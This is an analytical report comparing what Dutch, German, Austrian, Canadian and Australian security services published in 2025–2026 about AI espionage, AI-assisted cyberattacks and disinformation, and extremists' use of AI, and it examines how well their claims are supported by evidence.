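None of the services estimates how often visiting scientists pass on what they learn. The AIVD points out that Chinese law can force any citizen to cooperate with the state, even abroad. That is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that a particular student has passed anything on. Theft is also harder to identify in AI because researchers publish much of their work, and a scientist who takes home ideas from published papers has stolen nothing. Taking unpublished training methods may be theft.

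**Investment and takeover** give a buyer lawful access to a company's technology, patents and staff. A full takeover of an AI start-up would normally include the model weights, so the buyer would not need to steal them. Governments therefore screen foreign investments, and a buyer who expects a refusal has a motive to conceal its identity by investing through another company. The "disguised investments" that the AIVD mentions presumably work this way, though the AIVD does not describe one.

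According to the BfV, Chinese investors are returning to this method. The number of European companies in which they bought a stake recently rose after falling for years, and they still prefer Germany for both industry and high technology. Besides the loss of inventions, the BfV worries that a foreign owner can gain political influence or make a whole industry depend on its supplies. It cites Nexperia, a Dutch-Chinese chipmaker whose case threatened European carmakers with a chip shortage.

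Some states need equipment more than knowledge, so they buy dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the BfV, China acquires these goods through ordinary business or scientific cooperation and then uses them for military purposes. German authorities can do little to stop this, because the embargo covers only goods intended for the military and the EU's list of controlled goods still has many gaps. Russia exploits the same gaps by buying through China. Advanced chips, which developers need to train AI models, are the obvious AI-related item in this trade, but the BfV does not discuss them here.

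**Recruitment** means persuading someone with access to hand over information. The BfV gives an unusually full account of how Chinese services do this:

1. An officer picks a target who already has valuable access, or whose career looks likely to lead to it.
2. The officer approaches the target during a stay in China, for example around an academic event, or gets in touch online through LinkedIn or a cover organisation.
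3. The officer offers payment.
4. They meet in China or in a third country, where the officer runs less risk of arrest than in Germany.
5. Between meetings, the officer sometimes gives instructions through encrypted messages, especially on the Chinese service WeChat.

In 2025 CSIS noticed that Chinese civilian and military intelligence services had started to advertise jobs through cover companies on a growing number of recruitment websites. Intelligence officers no longer have to find every target themselves, because people apply without knowing who the employer is. CSIS says the advertisements exploit applicants' money troubles and career ambitions. Most applicants have no access to government secrets, but their CVs and personal details can lead the officers to friends and colleagues who do.

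CSIS writes mainly about government information here, but the advertisements also target people with access to companies' confidential information. An engineer at an AI laboratory would fit that description, though CSIS does not report that any has applied.

North Korean IT specialists conceal their origin to get jobs at foreign companies, including German ones. They do this mainly to earn money for the regime, but the BfV notes that some gain deep access to their employers' systems, and it cannot rule out that they pass on sensitive information. The AIVD observed attacks on Dutch companies and individuals that such workers carried out or assisted. Most were attempts to steal cryptocurrency, but the attackers also took sensitive data when they had the chance.

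**Hacking** requires no cooperation from the victim. The BfV says that the most sophisticated Chinese attacks in 2025 hit IT service providers, especially those working in satellite communications and aerospace. The hackers used zero-day flaws, weaknesses in software or hardware that are not yet publicly known. The BfV says a Chinese law in force since 2021 helps them by giving them quick access to newly discovered flaws before anyone has repaired them. Once inside a provider's network, the hackers stayed for long periods and looked for a way into its customers' networks.

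To hide where the attacks came from, they also hijacked home routers and other household devices, sent their traffic through them, and rented servers under invented names. In its report on 2024, the AIVD wrote that Chinese intelligence services and hacking groups leave part of the work to commercial IT companies, which supply equipment and tools and disguise data traffic. This allows the services and groups to carry out more attacks.

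Hacking is the most direct of these methods for stealing model weights, because weights are computer files. Many AI developers keep theirs on rented machines in someone else's data centre, so attacking a service provider first would be an effective way to reach them. This is an inference from how the industry works, as the BfV does not mention AI developers in its account of these attacks.

### Why there may be no stolen model in the reports

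Someone can copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights, by opening an ordinary account, asking the model a very large number of questions, and training another model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation. The AIVD, the BfV and CSIS do not discuss it in their chapters on espionage and technology. It does not fit well there, because nobody has to recruit an employee or break into a network, and a company may have trouble telling the culprit from a busy customer.

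Where AI developers are based probably explains part of why the reports don't mention theft of model weights. Most developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese, so the Dutch and German services have few such companies to protect. Canada has a lot of AI research for its size, but a university group that publishes its methods has less to steal than a company with a secret model. Some developers also let anyone download their weights, so no one needs to steal them.

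Victims may also want to keep quiet. A company that reports a break-in to a security service usually wants help, and publicity could drive away customers or investors. The service wants other companies to keep reporting break-ins. To satisfy both, it can describe the method without naming the company, as the BfV did with the high-tech company that APT 28 attacked. Prosecutors have less freedom to do this because they must set out the facts in court, as American prosecutors have done in a case about AI secrets.

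The reports are also too early to cover events of 2026. The BfV makes exceptions for especially important later events and for continuations of the previous year's cases, but anything the three services learned this year about attacks on AI laboratories would normally appear in their annual reports in spring or summer 2027.

### What the services advise

CSIS and its Five Eyes partners have responded with Secure Innovation, a programme that offers technology companies inexpensive measures for protecting their ideas and reputation. Businesses in all five countries can use the material. In 2025 CSIS hosted a workshop where the partners compared their experiences, and it plans to publish more guidance for Canadian businesses and universities.

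CSIS does not report how many companies have followed the advice or whether it has prevented any thefts. The programme's emphasis on low cost makes sense for start-ups, which often have valuable technology and no security staff. Advice of this kind can help a founder check who is behind an investor or a proposed research partnership, but it offers little protection against a state-backed hacker with a zero-day flaw, particularly one who comes in through a service provider.

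The AIVD tells organisations to begin by deciding which knowledge must never leave their control. An AI company might choose its model weights and unpublished training methods, and give fewer employees access to them. In its report on 2024, the AIVD also said that it advises ministries on export restrictions and investment screening, and examines Chinese investments in the Netherlands. It admitted that states such as China still find ways to take advantage of an open economy and open science.

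The BfV publishes security notices and information sheets for companies, including a new sheet in 2025 on weapons proliferation and sanctions evasion. It also holds security briefings together with other federal agencies, especially for small and medium-sized firms.

Since 2025, Dutch prosecutors have also been able to bring charges over intelligence activities in the Netherlands, as the AIVD notes in its chapter on China. If such cases reach court, later Dutch reports will be able to cite judgments against specific defendants and describe what they took, as the BfV does.

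## AI in cyberattacks and disinformation: what the annual reports document

The Dutch and German services report more about adversaries using AI than about adversaries stealing it. Their reports on 2025 link AI to Russian hacking, false posts before Germany's federal election, and a fictitious young woman from Brandenburg who promoted a political party. But many of their sentences describe what AI makes possible, and these are easy to mistake for accounts of what somebody did.

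Often a single verb shows whether a service has observed a use of AI or is only describing what the technology can do. If a service writes that Russia spread AI-generated videos in February, it is reporting something it observed, and outsiders can look for the videos. It has reported no such use if it writes only that AI can produce these videos in large numbers. Some claims fall in between. A service that writes that certain hackers are able to automate part of their work with AI has presumably seen some sign of this, but it does not say how often it happens.

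### Cyberattacks in the Dutch reports

The AIVD makes the broadest claim, that generative AI helps people with limited technical knowledge to automate cyberattacks, which makes faster and larger attacks possible. This claim combines two effects. If AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, new and inexperienced attackers should appear, and if it saves time, groups the services already know should attack more often. The AIVD does not say whether it has seen either.

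It makes this claim in a passage about states, which is a little odd, because states already employ skilled hackers and need the help least. But states also use amateurs. In 2025 a minor mapped the computer networks of embassies and other organisations in The Hague at the request of a pro-Russian hacker group, and the police made arrests after the MIVD sent an official notice. AI could make such a helper more useful, but neither Dutch service mentions AI in connection with the case.

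Generative AI can also help defenders, and the AIVD does not estimate which side gains more. In its chapter on cyber threats, it does call the contest unequal, because Dutch organisations have to defend themselves against states that operate under different laws.

In the same chapter, the AIVD writes that more and more attackers succeed with the help of automation, for example by searching systematically for weaknesses or attacking several targets at once. Automation does not necessarily mean AI here, since hackers automated their work with ordinary programs long before generative AI existed. Two sentences later, the AIVD writes that AI is considerably speeding up the development of new means and methods of attack. It states this as a fact and gives no example or measurement.

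It then quotes a calmer passage from the 2025 national cyber security assessment, to which it contributed. The Dutch counterterrorism coordinator, who publishes that assessment, argues that more complex threats do not necessarily require more complex defences, because many incidents happen when organisations neglect basic precautions. The first steps for an average company are therefore the same whether or not the attacker uses AI.

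The most specific Dutch claim is about Russia. On page 12 of its *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the MIVD says that Russia's capacity for cyberattacks is growing and that Russian hackers can attack at a high tempo. One reason it gives is that they can partly automate their attacks, including with AI.

The MIVD gives automation as one of several reasons for the tempo, and says that it covers only part of an attack and that AI is only one of the means. This is a narrower claim than "Russia automates its cyberattacks with AI". The MIVD does not say which group does this, since when, or how much time it saves. Still, its claim is about real hackers whom it investigates, which makes it better evidence than the AIVD's general remark about limited technical knowledge.

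The AIVD published the finding in nearly the same words in its own report two days later and attributed it to both services. They investigate the Russian threat together, so the two reports describe a single finding.

A higher tempo may have causes other than AI. The MIVD also reports that the number of Russian hacking groups is growing. It explains why Chinese hackers adapt so quickly without mentioning AI. According to the MIVD, the Chinese army reorganised its cyber units in 2024 and brought their technical capabilities together. A large network of companies and research institutions supplies the hackers with specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software, and several parts of one army unit competed to find weaknesses in the same type of device. The MIVD judges that China is now probably on a par with the United States in offensive cyber capability. Chinese hackers may well use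 AI too, but greater speed alone does not show that they do.

The Dutch services do not mention AI in the two Russian operations they describe in most detail, so these accounts do not show how much AI contributes. In one, a group they call LAUNDRY BEAR stole the work contact details of Dutch police employees. In the other, a Russian actor tried to get into the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of dignitaries, soldiers and officials around the world, and succeeded with several Dutch government employees. The AIVD writes that state hackers sometimes posed as a messaging service's chatbot, but a person can pretend to be a chatbot without using one.

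It is also unclear how much the threat grew. In the main text of its cyber chapter, the AIVD writes that the threat from states with offensive cyber programmes is greater than it had previously estimated, but in the margin summary it writes that the threat is greater than before. Only the second statement describes an increase. The first would also be true if the hackers were just as dangerous in 2024 and the AIVD had since learned more about them. AI could help explain an increase in the threat, but not a correction to an old estimate.

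### Cyberattacks in the German report

The BfV begins its chapter on cyberattacks by stating that attacks on Germany are becoming more complex. It gives three reasons: the spread of digital technology, modern technical developments "for example on the basis of AI", and a new division of labour between states and the companies they hire. The BfV then explains the third reason by describing private hacking firms that work for intelligence services, but the chapter does not mention AI again.

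The BfV then describes groups and cases for about nine pages without connecting any of them to AI. Some of the attacks were not technically advanced. The Russian group APT 28 stole internal data from a German political foundation and used the contacts it found there for a broad campaign of deceptive messages against the federal administration. The malware it tried to install was publicly available. In other operations that year, APT 28 used high-quality programs, some built for its own use.

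Many of these attacks began with a convincing message. Another Russian group, APT 29, approached think tanks with invitations to video conferences with supposed researchers. Iranian hackers worked hard to deceive exiles and journalists. A language model would help write such messages, particularly in a foreign language, but the victim of a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. Hackers use AI on their side and investigators mostly see the result, so a service could miss a great deal of AI use even in attacks that it detects and studies carefully. The company that runs the model may see more, and some AI companies publish their own findings.

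The AIVD's claim about limited technical knowledge may best fit pro-Russian hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. The BfV writes that they started with fairly simple attacks and now use more demanding methods, including against industrial control systems. It doesn't name AI as a cause. AI could have helped them improve, but so could practice or help from the Russian state, and the BfV is following up indications that they have links to the state.

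In the outlook of its report on the past year, the BfV predicts that AI-assisted content and attack tools will become more important in Russian disinformation and influence operations.

### The German election of February 2025

The BfV's clearest report of an observed use of AI is about disinformation. The BfV detected covert Russian attempts to influence Germany's early federal election of 23 February 2025, mostly during the campaign. It writes that videos, texts and images containing false information circulated online, some of them AI-generated. Various groups, including right-wing extremists, took up the stories.

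The BfV gives two examples. Videos posted on X in February appeared to show postal vote fraud, and others were meant to discredit the leading candidates of two parties. The BfV attributes both to a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The German government blamed Russia for this campaign on 12 December 2025, after a formal procedure to which the BfV contributed, and summoned the Russian ambassador. Few claims about AI in the annual reports include a date, a named campaign and a responsible state. CSIS, for instance, writes that Russian proxies use AI but gives no example.

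However, the BfV does not say how much of the material AI produced beyond "some", or whether that included these particular videos. Brandenburg's interior ministry, in its own account of the campaign, describes the videos of Storm-1516 as manipulated or staged. Some of the election videos it mentions seemed to show ballot papers going through a shredder, and others showed ballots that left out candidates of the Alternative for Germany (AfD) party. The election authorities found that the papers were not genuine. Somebody could have made such a video with AI, or with just a printer, a shredder and a phone. The government's finding establishes who was behind the campaign, but the BfV does not say how much the campaign depended on AI.

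Storm-1516, as the BfV describes it, also still needs people for a lot of its work. The campaign puts false articles and videos on websites that imitate news outlets, and social media accounts with large followings then share them. The EU has imposed sanctions on some of the influencers involved. The BfV notes that the campaign responds flexibly and at short notice to German political debates. AI can make it faster to turn an idea into a video, but people still have to follow German politics and recruit the influencers.

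Elsewhere the BfV writes, without giving an example, that those who spread disinformation use AI techniques such as deepfakes to create believable images and sound. It also lists ways states persecute their critics abroad, and puts AI in brackets after "intimidation". It cites a campaign against the leaders of France, Britain and Germany during their joint trip to Kyiv, but does not mention AI in describing it.

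### How AI is supposed to help: Brandenburg's special chapter

The fullest explanation comes from the state of Brandenburg, whose domestic security service is a department of the interior ministry. In June 2026 the ministry published an eleven-page special chapter on AI and manipulation ahead of the rest of its yearly report, the Ministerium des Innern und für Kommunales des Landes Brandenburg's *Verfassungsschutzbericht des Landes Brandenburg 2025*. It divides disinformation into three steps, which often overlap:

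1. Production: somebody creates or alters a text, image, recording or video.
2. Placement: profiles, channels, websites or groups put it into circulation.
3. Reach: the material spreads, in order to distort what the public perceives.

The ministry says AI can help with all three. It expects the effect to come mostly from speed, quantity and a good choice of existing conflicts, and less from a single perfect forgery.

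AI most clearly reduces the work of producing articles. A fake newspaper needs a steady supply of them, and ten newspapers need ten times as many. With a language model, one person can write a story once and have it reworded for every site and audience. A foreign service also needs natural German, and AI translation makes that easier to produce, though the ministry does not mention this.

The Brandenburg ministry applies the argument to Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that copies the look of German media such as *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit* and *Bild*. The web addresses often differ only slightly from the real ones, and readers who recognise the design are less likely to question the article. The ministry refers readers to an analysis of the copied websites by Bavaria's domestic security service and an investigation by the newsroom Correctiv. It writes that AI can produce texts, pictures and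 headlines for such sites automatically and in many versions, but it doesn't say how many Doppelgänger articles AI wrote.

The ministry gives a real example of placement. "Larissa Wagner", whom it calls the "Brandenburg-Mädel" (Brandenburg girl), was a synthetic person on social media who claimed to come from the small town of Senftenberg. Her profile mixed everyday subjects with politics, including advertising for the AfD. She also appeared as a supposed intern at *COMPACT*, a magazine that the ministry describes as right-wing extremist. The ministry thinks that a local girl wins trust more easily in Brandenburg, where many people get their news from local groups and messaging channels. It later writes that the case shows the method already worked in 2025. But it does not report how many followers she had or whether she changed anyone's mind, so the case shows only that somebody tried the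 method.

It also describes AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers who weep or give up. Here the ministry relies on fact-checks by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle and the news agency AFP. These are public, so readers can check them, unlike the Dutch finding about Russian hackers. But journalists detected the fakes, so this example shows little about what the service found out itself.

The Brandenburg ministry writes that pro-Russian networks also try to reach more people through chatbots, by putting large amounts of material online for the chatbots to repeat. The propaganda then looks to users like a neutral summary. The ministry cites outside studies for this, including one by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. It adds that AI content of this kind now appears in local discussions in Brandenburg, but gives no example.

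Although the chapter uses strong language, the ministry writes that deepfakes are not the norm and so far play a fairly minor part in most users' digital lives. It worries that the mere expectation of forgery could undermine trust in the media, the state and elections. That is plausible, but warnings like this could also weaken trust, since readers who hear often enough that videos may be fake could start to doubt real ones. The ministry seems aware of this, and says near the beginning that it does not want to cast general suspicion on digital content.

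### Reach and effect

Neither German authority publishes figures on how many people saw the fakes. The BfV comes closest by rating the reach of the presumably Russian disinformation campaigns it detected as mostly low, though in several cases they reached more people. It does not define "low". In its chapter on disinformation, it adds that such operations often fail to reach a broad public and mostly catch on with people at the political margins.

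The Brandenburg ministry writes that AI considerably increases the speed and reach of disinformation, also without giving figures. This does not contradict the BfV's assessment of how large that reach is, because reach could double and still be low.

Whether cheaper production increases a campaign's reach depends on how many people see each fake. Suppose a campaign used to publish 100 fakes that each reached 5,000 people, and AI now lets it publish 1,000. If the average audience falls to 500 because the fakes compete for the same attention, the total stays at 500,000 views.

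Mass-producing fakes could matter even if most reach few people, because a few posts do spread widely and a campaign may need only one success. If each fake has a 1 per cent chance of spreading widely, independently of the others, a campaign with 100 fakes has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a campaign with 1,000 is almost certain to have one. The BfV's finding of low reach with a few exceptions fits this pattern. But the chance of success per fake might fall as the number of fakes grows, and the BfV gives no figures that would show whether it does.

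The effect of disinformation is harder to establish than its reach, because people can watch a video without believing it, or believe it and vote as they would have anyway. The ministry argues that a vague impression that something is wrong is often enough to plant doubt, even if the authorities later correct the story, but it cites no survey or experiment to support this. The BfV reports that Russian disinformation intensified in 2025 and increased around the election. This increase doesn't show what AI contributed, because an election gives foreign states a reason to step up their efforts with or without AI.

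### What would show that AI makes the threat larger

To show that AI made a threat larger, a service would have to compare attacks or campaigns that used AI with similar ones that did not, or one group's work before and after it adopted AI. None of the four services publishes such a comparison with its claims about cyberattacks and disinformation.

| Claim | Evidence the service gives | What would test the claim |
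|---|---|---|
| AI lets people with limited technical knowledge automate more of an attack (AIVD) | None | Cases in which unskilled attackers used AI for steps they could not manage before |
| AI contributes to the high tempo of Russian attacks (AIVD and MIVD) | A joint finding without a case or figure | Attacks per group and year, with traces of AI in the hackers' tools |
| AI is among the reasons why attacks are becoming more complex (BfV) | Many cases, none connected to AI | One group's methods before and after it began to use AI |
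| AI increases the reach of disinformation (Brandenburg) | Outside studies, fact-checks and one invented person | Real viewers of AI-made and other fakes from the same campaign |

The evidence on disinformation would be the easiest to publish. The fakes were public, so listing them with dates, approximate views and a note on how each was made would seldom expose a secret source. The BfV must have had some basis for rating their reach as mostly low, and it could publish the range of views. It would need to exclude views by automated accounts, which can make a failed post look popular.

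Cyberattacks are harder to report publicly, because attackers can learn from details about their tools which of their activities a service has detected. Annual totals would reveal less, but they include only the attacks that services notice. The BfV and the Dutch services assume that many attacks go undetected, so a rising total might reflect better detection rather than more attacks.

To find out what AI adds to cyberattacks, investigators would have to ask whether each attack would have failed, taken longer or hit fewer victims without it. Counting the attacks that involve AI would not be enough, because hackers use AI for some of the same reasons as everybody else. The share of attacks that involve AI will therefore probably rise as the tools spread, even if the attacks do no more damage.

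## Extremists' use of AI in the German, Austrian and Dutch reports

German domestic security services watch extremists as well as foreign spies and hackers. In German usage, extremists are people who work to abolish human dignity, democracy or the rule of law. In the service of Rhineland-Palatinate, a state in western Germany, four of the ten units deal with extremism, and only one covers espionage, official secrets and cyber security. German services may start watching people before anyone has broken a law, and they get much of their information from public sources such as social media. They were therefore bound to come across the pictures and songs that extremists began to make with AI.

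Two German state services cover the subject at length. Verfassungsschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Verfassungsschutzbericht des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen über das Jahr 2025* has a fourteen-page chapter on AI. The state's interior minister, Herbert Reul, notes in the foreword that it is the first such chapter in the series. Verfassungsschutz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* (2026) has a ten-page article on AI and extremism, one of three on subjects that cut across the usual chapters.

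Both services also try to keep young people away from extremist groups. In North Rhine-Westphalia this work accounted for about 10 million of the service's 24 million euros in 2025, which may be why parts of its chapter read like teaching material. German law requires the state services to cooperate with one another and with the federal BfV, so their claims are not always independent.

### Propaganda

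Most of the real examples concern propaganda, because extremists publish it. Verfassungsschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen opens its passage on the far right with a deepfake in which police officers stop a car driven by Adolf Hitler, who shouts at them and drives off. It writes that right-wing extremists use AI mainly for pictures, often caricatures of refugees, politicians and other people they regard as enemies. Some also run social media profiles made up entirely of AI-generated material. The service calls the characters in them AI influencers and says they appeal to children and teenagers with images and jokes that seem harmless.

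Its most detailed example is Lara Labun, supposedly a 16-year-old schoolgirl from Münster. She is the heroine of *Lara: Die blonde Rebellin* (Lara, the blonde rebel), which its promoters advertise as a coming-of-age novel about friendship and first love. She appears as an AI-generated figure in memes and videos on social media. She resembles Larissa Wagner, the invented woman from Brandenburg, except that anyone who knows the novel can tell that Lara is fictional. The service uses the project in its prevention events. It does not report how many people follow Lara or have read the book.

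Both state services write about AI-generated music. According to Verfassungsschutz Rheinland-Pfalz, extremists can now produce a song in minutes, in almost any genre, and it sounds nearly as professional as older far-right recordings. Listeners usually can't find out who made it. This anonymity makes extremists bolder about publishing drastic material and makes the service's investigations harder. Streaming platforms forbid calls for violence but unintentionally let through songs that express the ideology in code.

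Verfassungsschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen names a song that right-wing extremists shared, "Verknallt in einen Talahon" by the Austrian producer Butterbro. The song plays satirically on stereotypes of mostly Arab migrants and was the first entirely AI-made song to enter the German singles chart. Its chart position is a rare piece of evidence about reach that outsiders can check. But the service does not call Butterbro an extremist, so the case shows that an AI song can become popular and that extremists will share one they like, but not that a song of their own has done as well.

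The federal BfV's clearest example is the Russian disinformation before the 2025 election, which was partly made with AI. Here too, right-wing extremists spread stories that others had invented.

Among Islamists, supporters of the terrorist organisation Islamic State (IS) use AI most deliberately. Verfassungsschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen writes that they have used it for some time to make videos and pictures and to write and translate texts. It reproduces an image from an IS news programme made with AI. Both state services also cite *Voice of Khorasan*, an online magazine of the IS branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which in 2025 called using AI a religious duty for jihadists. Since both rely on the same magazine, their agreement on this point adds little evidence. Only the North Rhine-Westphalia service adds that this claim soon gave way to a milder line.

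The Austrian service, the DSN, reports much the same trend. It writes in its *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* (2026) that Islamist and terrorist organisations increasingly used AI to translate and to produce images, videos and sound. Translation matters in Austria because IS supporters set up unofficial channels in 2025 mainly to spread propaganda in German. The DSN does not say whether these channels used AI.

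Other movements appear to use AI less purposefully. In North Rhine-Westphalia, secular pro-Palestinian groups under extremist influence spread emotional AI pictures about the war in Gaza, as did supporters of the Ülkücü movement, Turkish right-wing extremists also known as the Grey Wolves. The service found only isolated signs that political Salafists, who preach a very strict form of Islam and seek political influence, use AI to translate their missionary videos. It saw no strategy behind this and observed that non-violent Islamists generally use AI much as other people do.

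Left-wing extremists used AI only occasionally in 2025. The service shows one example, a post by a communist youth group in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Most of its passage on them covers possible future uses, such as automated accounts with invented profile pictures.

### Faster and more anonymous radicalisation

Verfassungsschutz Rheinland-Pfalz makes the broadest claim about how people become extremists, writing that AI makes the process faster, more individual and more anonymous. A chatbot can answer one person's questions at any hour without anyone else knowing. AI also lets propagandists adapt a message to a particular audience, and people are more likely to accept false reports that fit what they already believe.

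The service supports this claim with local cases. Young Salafists in Rhineland-Palatinate asked chatbots what Islamic law allows and forbids, and confided very personal matters to them in the hope of guidance. The service says that many answers on Islamic law were quite well founded, but the wrong ones sounded just as convincing. It notes that chatbots now compete with Salafist influencers on social media, who used to be the usual source of such advice.

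These cases show that young extremists confide in chatbots, but they are weak evidence that chatbots radicalise anyone. The people were already Salafists when the service noticed them, and the service does not report that any became more extreme afterwards. Chatbots could even help by competing with influencers, if they give milder answers than a preacher would. The service sees a risk instead, because a chatbot will also answer in the style of an Islamist influencer if asked.

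An Austrian case shows that someone can radicalise quickly without any known help from AI. On 15 February 2025 a 23-year-old Syrian killed one person and injured five others with a knife in Villach. According to the DSN, he came from a non-religious background and became seriously interested in Islam only in 2024. Like the young Salafists in Rhineland-Palatinate, he wanted answers to religious questions. He looked for them on websites and social networks and ended up on IS propaganda pages. The DSN calls his radicalisation short, intense and typical of many people it is investigating, and does not mention a chatbot.

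Verfassungsschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen writes that IS uses chatbots to make first contact with possible recruits before a human recruiter takes over. If this works, one recruiter could deal with many more people. The service gives no date or place, and does not say whether anyone joined this way.

The AIVD also reports a growing number of young jihadists, and people under 24 now make up a third of the jihadists it investigates. To explain the growth, it points to social media, where young jihadists post propaganda on a large scale and easily meet like-minded people, though most of these contacts stay superficial. The AIVD does not mention AI in its eleven-page chapter on extremism, although it says elsewhere in the report that technology makes methods of attack more accessible.

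### Help with planning attacks

Evidence is weakest for the potentially most harmful uses of AI. Verfassungsschutz Rheinland-Pfalz argues that a chatbot could give step-by-step help to a determined jihadist who lacks technical skills. This would matter most for people who act alone and have no organisation to train them. The service concedes that a chatbot does not turn every jihadist into a top terrorist.

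The report varies in how strongly it links AI to attack planning. The article's summary states as fact that AI makes attacks easier to plan. In the foreword, the interior minister, Achim Schwickert, writes that extremists can, in an extreme case, use AI to plan attacks. The article itself explains what chatbots can do but names nobody who has used one to plan an attack.

Verfassungsschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen writes in half a sentence that AI helps right-wing extremists plan and carry out "Aktionen". The word can mean anything from hanging a banner on a roof to an attack, and the agency gives no example.

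The DSN comes closest to describing a real case. It forecasts that AI could become important in preparing jihadist attacks, and cites past attempts to get bomb-making instructions from AI. It does not say who made these attempts, in which country, or whether the AI gave them anything useful. MI5 is about as specific when it says it has caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance.

The DSN's three case studies of Islamists make a useful comparison because they describe at length how people prepared and do not mention AI. One is about a 15-year-old Austrian who planned an attack on Vienna's Westbahnhof railway station. Investigators searched his home in February 2025 and found bomb-making instructions and materials. He had discussed the attack through a messaging service with someone who claimed to belong to the IS branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A court gave him a partly suspended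 24-month sentence. Soon after his release he took up his plans again, and police found web searches about attacks and explosives on his phone. Unless the DSN left out his use of AI, the case shows that a teenager could find both instructions and an adviser without it.

The service in Rhineland-Palatinate worries about what would happen if a chatbot replaced the adviser. Security services often learn of a plot because the plotter talks to someone, and some of their informants belong to extremist groups. Someone who plans alone with a chatbot gives the services fewer chances to find out. But the boy in Vienna came to the DSN's attention through terrorist propaganda on his TikTok profile, and using a chatbot would not necessarily have stopped him from posting it.

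The DSN writes that people who plan attacks in Austria mostly consider explosives or firearms first, but usually end up with knives because the alternatives are too difficult. It found that lone attackers across Europe still used simple means in 2025. This suggests that AI had not yet given many of them enough technical help to overcome that difficulty, though the police may have stopped more ambitious plots early.

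Technical help would also matter less to some extremists than to others. The AIVD writes that violent anti-institutional extremists, who believe that an evil elite oppresses the population, are mostly over 45 and relatively often know how to handle weapons. A teenager who has only read propaganda would have more to gain from such help.

### How common the use is

The two state services disagree about how important AI has become. Verfassungsschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen writes that it already plays a central role in producing right-wing extremist memes and music. Verfassungsschutz Rheinland-Pfalz writes, in its passage on music, that AI is not yet a central tool of propaganda, though two pages earlier it states that artificial propaganda is flooding social networks. The extremist scenes in the two states may differ, or AI may be central to making memes without being central to propaganda as a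 whole. Neither service reports what share of the songs or pictures it saw came from AI, so readers can't settle the question.

Verfassungsschutz Nordrhein-Westfalen describes the use of AI as "isolated" among political Salafists and occasional on the left, while right-wing extremists produce whole AI profiles "not infrequently". This wording allows a rough comparison between movements but reveals little about total use. The service says that AI use is hard to quantify, but only when discussing cyberattacks by foreign intelligence services. As evidence of AI use in that area, it cites notes to the developer that an AI model left in the source code of malware. It knows of no cyberattack that an AI carried out by itself.

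The services' findings also depend on where they look. Because propaganda is public and chatbot conversations are private, the services will probably see far more propaganda even if both are common. They may also miss more AI songs and pictures as these get harder to recognise.

Some figures on extremists' use of AI would be fairly easy to collect. The DSN recorded 306 Islamist offences in 2025, 172 of them online, up from a total of 215 the year before. It could also count the cases in which investigators found that a suspect had used AI. Austrian authorities carried out 129 searches in connection with Islamist extremism that year, and phones and computers often hold records of what their owners asked a chatbot. The AIVD could do something similar for the people about whom it sent official notices, including 19 for jihadism and 8 for threats of right-wing extremist violence.

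Even a complete count would not show whether these people would have acted without AI. To judge that, investigators would need to know when each suspect started using it. The Villach attacker wrote down violent fantasies some weeks before the attack, bought the knife a few days before, and swore allegiance to IS on video two days before. If someone like him had consulted a chatbot only after deciding to kill, it might have changed his method or his chances of success, but it could not explain the decision. If the conversations had come before the decision and had encouraged him, the case for blaming the chatbot would be much stronger.

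## Directors' speeches in Australia and Canada

In his annual threat speech of February 2025, Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, warned that recommendation software could steer extremist material towards teenagers who are looking for meaning and company. The German and Austrian services write about extremists' own use of AI, but this danger would exist even if extremists never used it.

A director has time for only a few stories in a speech. Burgess (2024) said in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024* that ASIO disrupts Australia's adversaries without publicity 99 per cent of the time. In June 2026 he said he had chosen his examples by going back to a "randomly selected" week in the red notebook where he records decisions and meetings. That week ASIO was dealing with more than 40 priority counter-terrorism cases, of which he described three, along with four investigations into foreign states.

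The cases Burgess described were not a random sample, even if the week was. He said there were many other operations he could not discuss, including attempts to manipulate Australian democracy. If ASIO has caught a foreign state spreading AI-generated disinformation, that case is probably among them. A royal commission and a criminal trial also limited what he could say about the Bondi attack.

The directors said little about how they reached their conclusions. Burgess described in general terms how ASIO's Futures Team prepared its outlook to 2030, but not how it arrived at any particular forecast about AI. Dan Rogers, the director of CSIS, described no method in his November 2025 speech.

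### What Burgess predicted in February 2025

Burgess did not mention AI in his February 2024 speech, fifteen months after the release of ChatGPT, although he could have raised it in his main story. He described a foreign intelligence unit, which ASIO calls the "A-team", that looked for Australians on professional networking sites. Its members posed as consultants and recruiters and could send hundreds of friend requests a day. On one site alone, 14,000 Australians advertised that they had a security clearance or worked in intelligence.

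Burgess advised people to be suspicious of approaches that looked copied and pasted. A language model could remove that warning sign by using profile details to write a different message to each of the 14,000 people. Burgess did not make this point, but it helps explain what he forecast a year later.

In the 2025 speech Burgess looked ahead five years and made three predictions about AI, which together take up fewer than ninety words.

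Burgess said that advances in technology, particularly AI and growing pools of personal data online, would help foreign services with espionage and foreign interference. He did not explain why the combination matters, but a service that has stolen or bought millions of records still has to find the few people worth approaching. Software that can sort the records by job, debts or family abroad would save it a great deal of work.

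He said AI would enable disinformation, including deepfakes and false stories, that could erode trust in institutions. CSIS had already reported a deepfake campaign against Canadian politicians in 2023, so he was predicting something that had already happened. It would have been more useful to predict how common such campaigns would become in Australia, or how many people they would fool.

He predicted that by 2030 a generation of minors who had spent all their formative years online would reach the age at which people are vulnerable to radicalisation. If technology kept to its current course, he said, they would find extremist material more easily, and "AI-fuelled algorithms" would make it more likely to reach them.

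Recommendation algorithms are an older kind of AI than chatbots and image generators. They select the next video or post, usually to keep the user watching, and can promote a propaganda film made entirely without AI. The harm does not fit the usual categories well. It is not adversary misuse, because the company running the algorithm does not want to radicalise anyone, or loss of control, because the company can change the algorithm whenever it likes.

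ASIO had reviewed its counter-terrorism cases since 2013 and found that the median age at which minors first came under investigation was now 15. About 85 per cent of the minors were male, and fewer than 17 per cent were born abroad. These figures do not show what part recommendation algorithms played in their radicalisation, which would take data from the platforms or from the suspects' phones.

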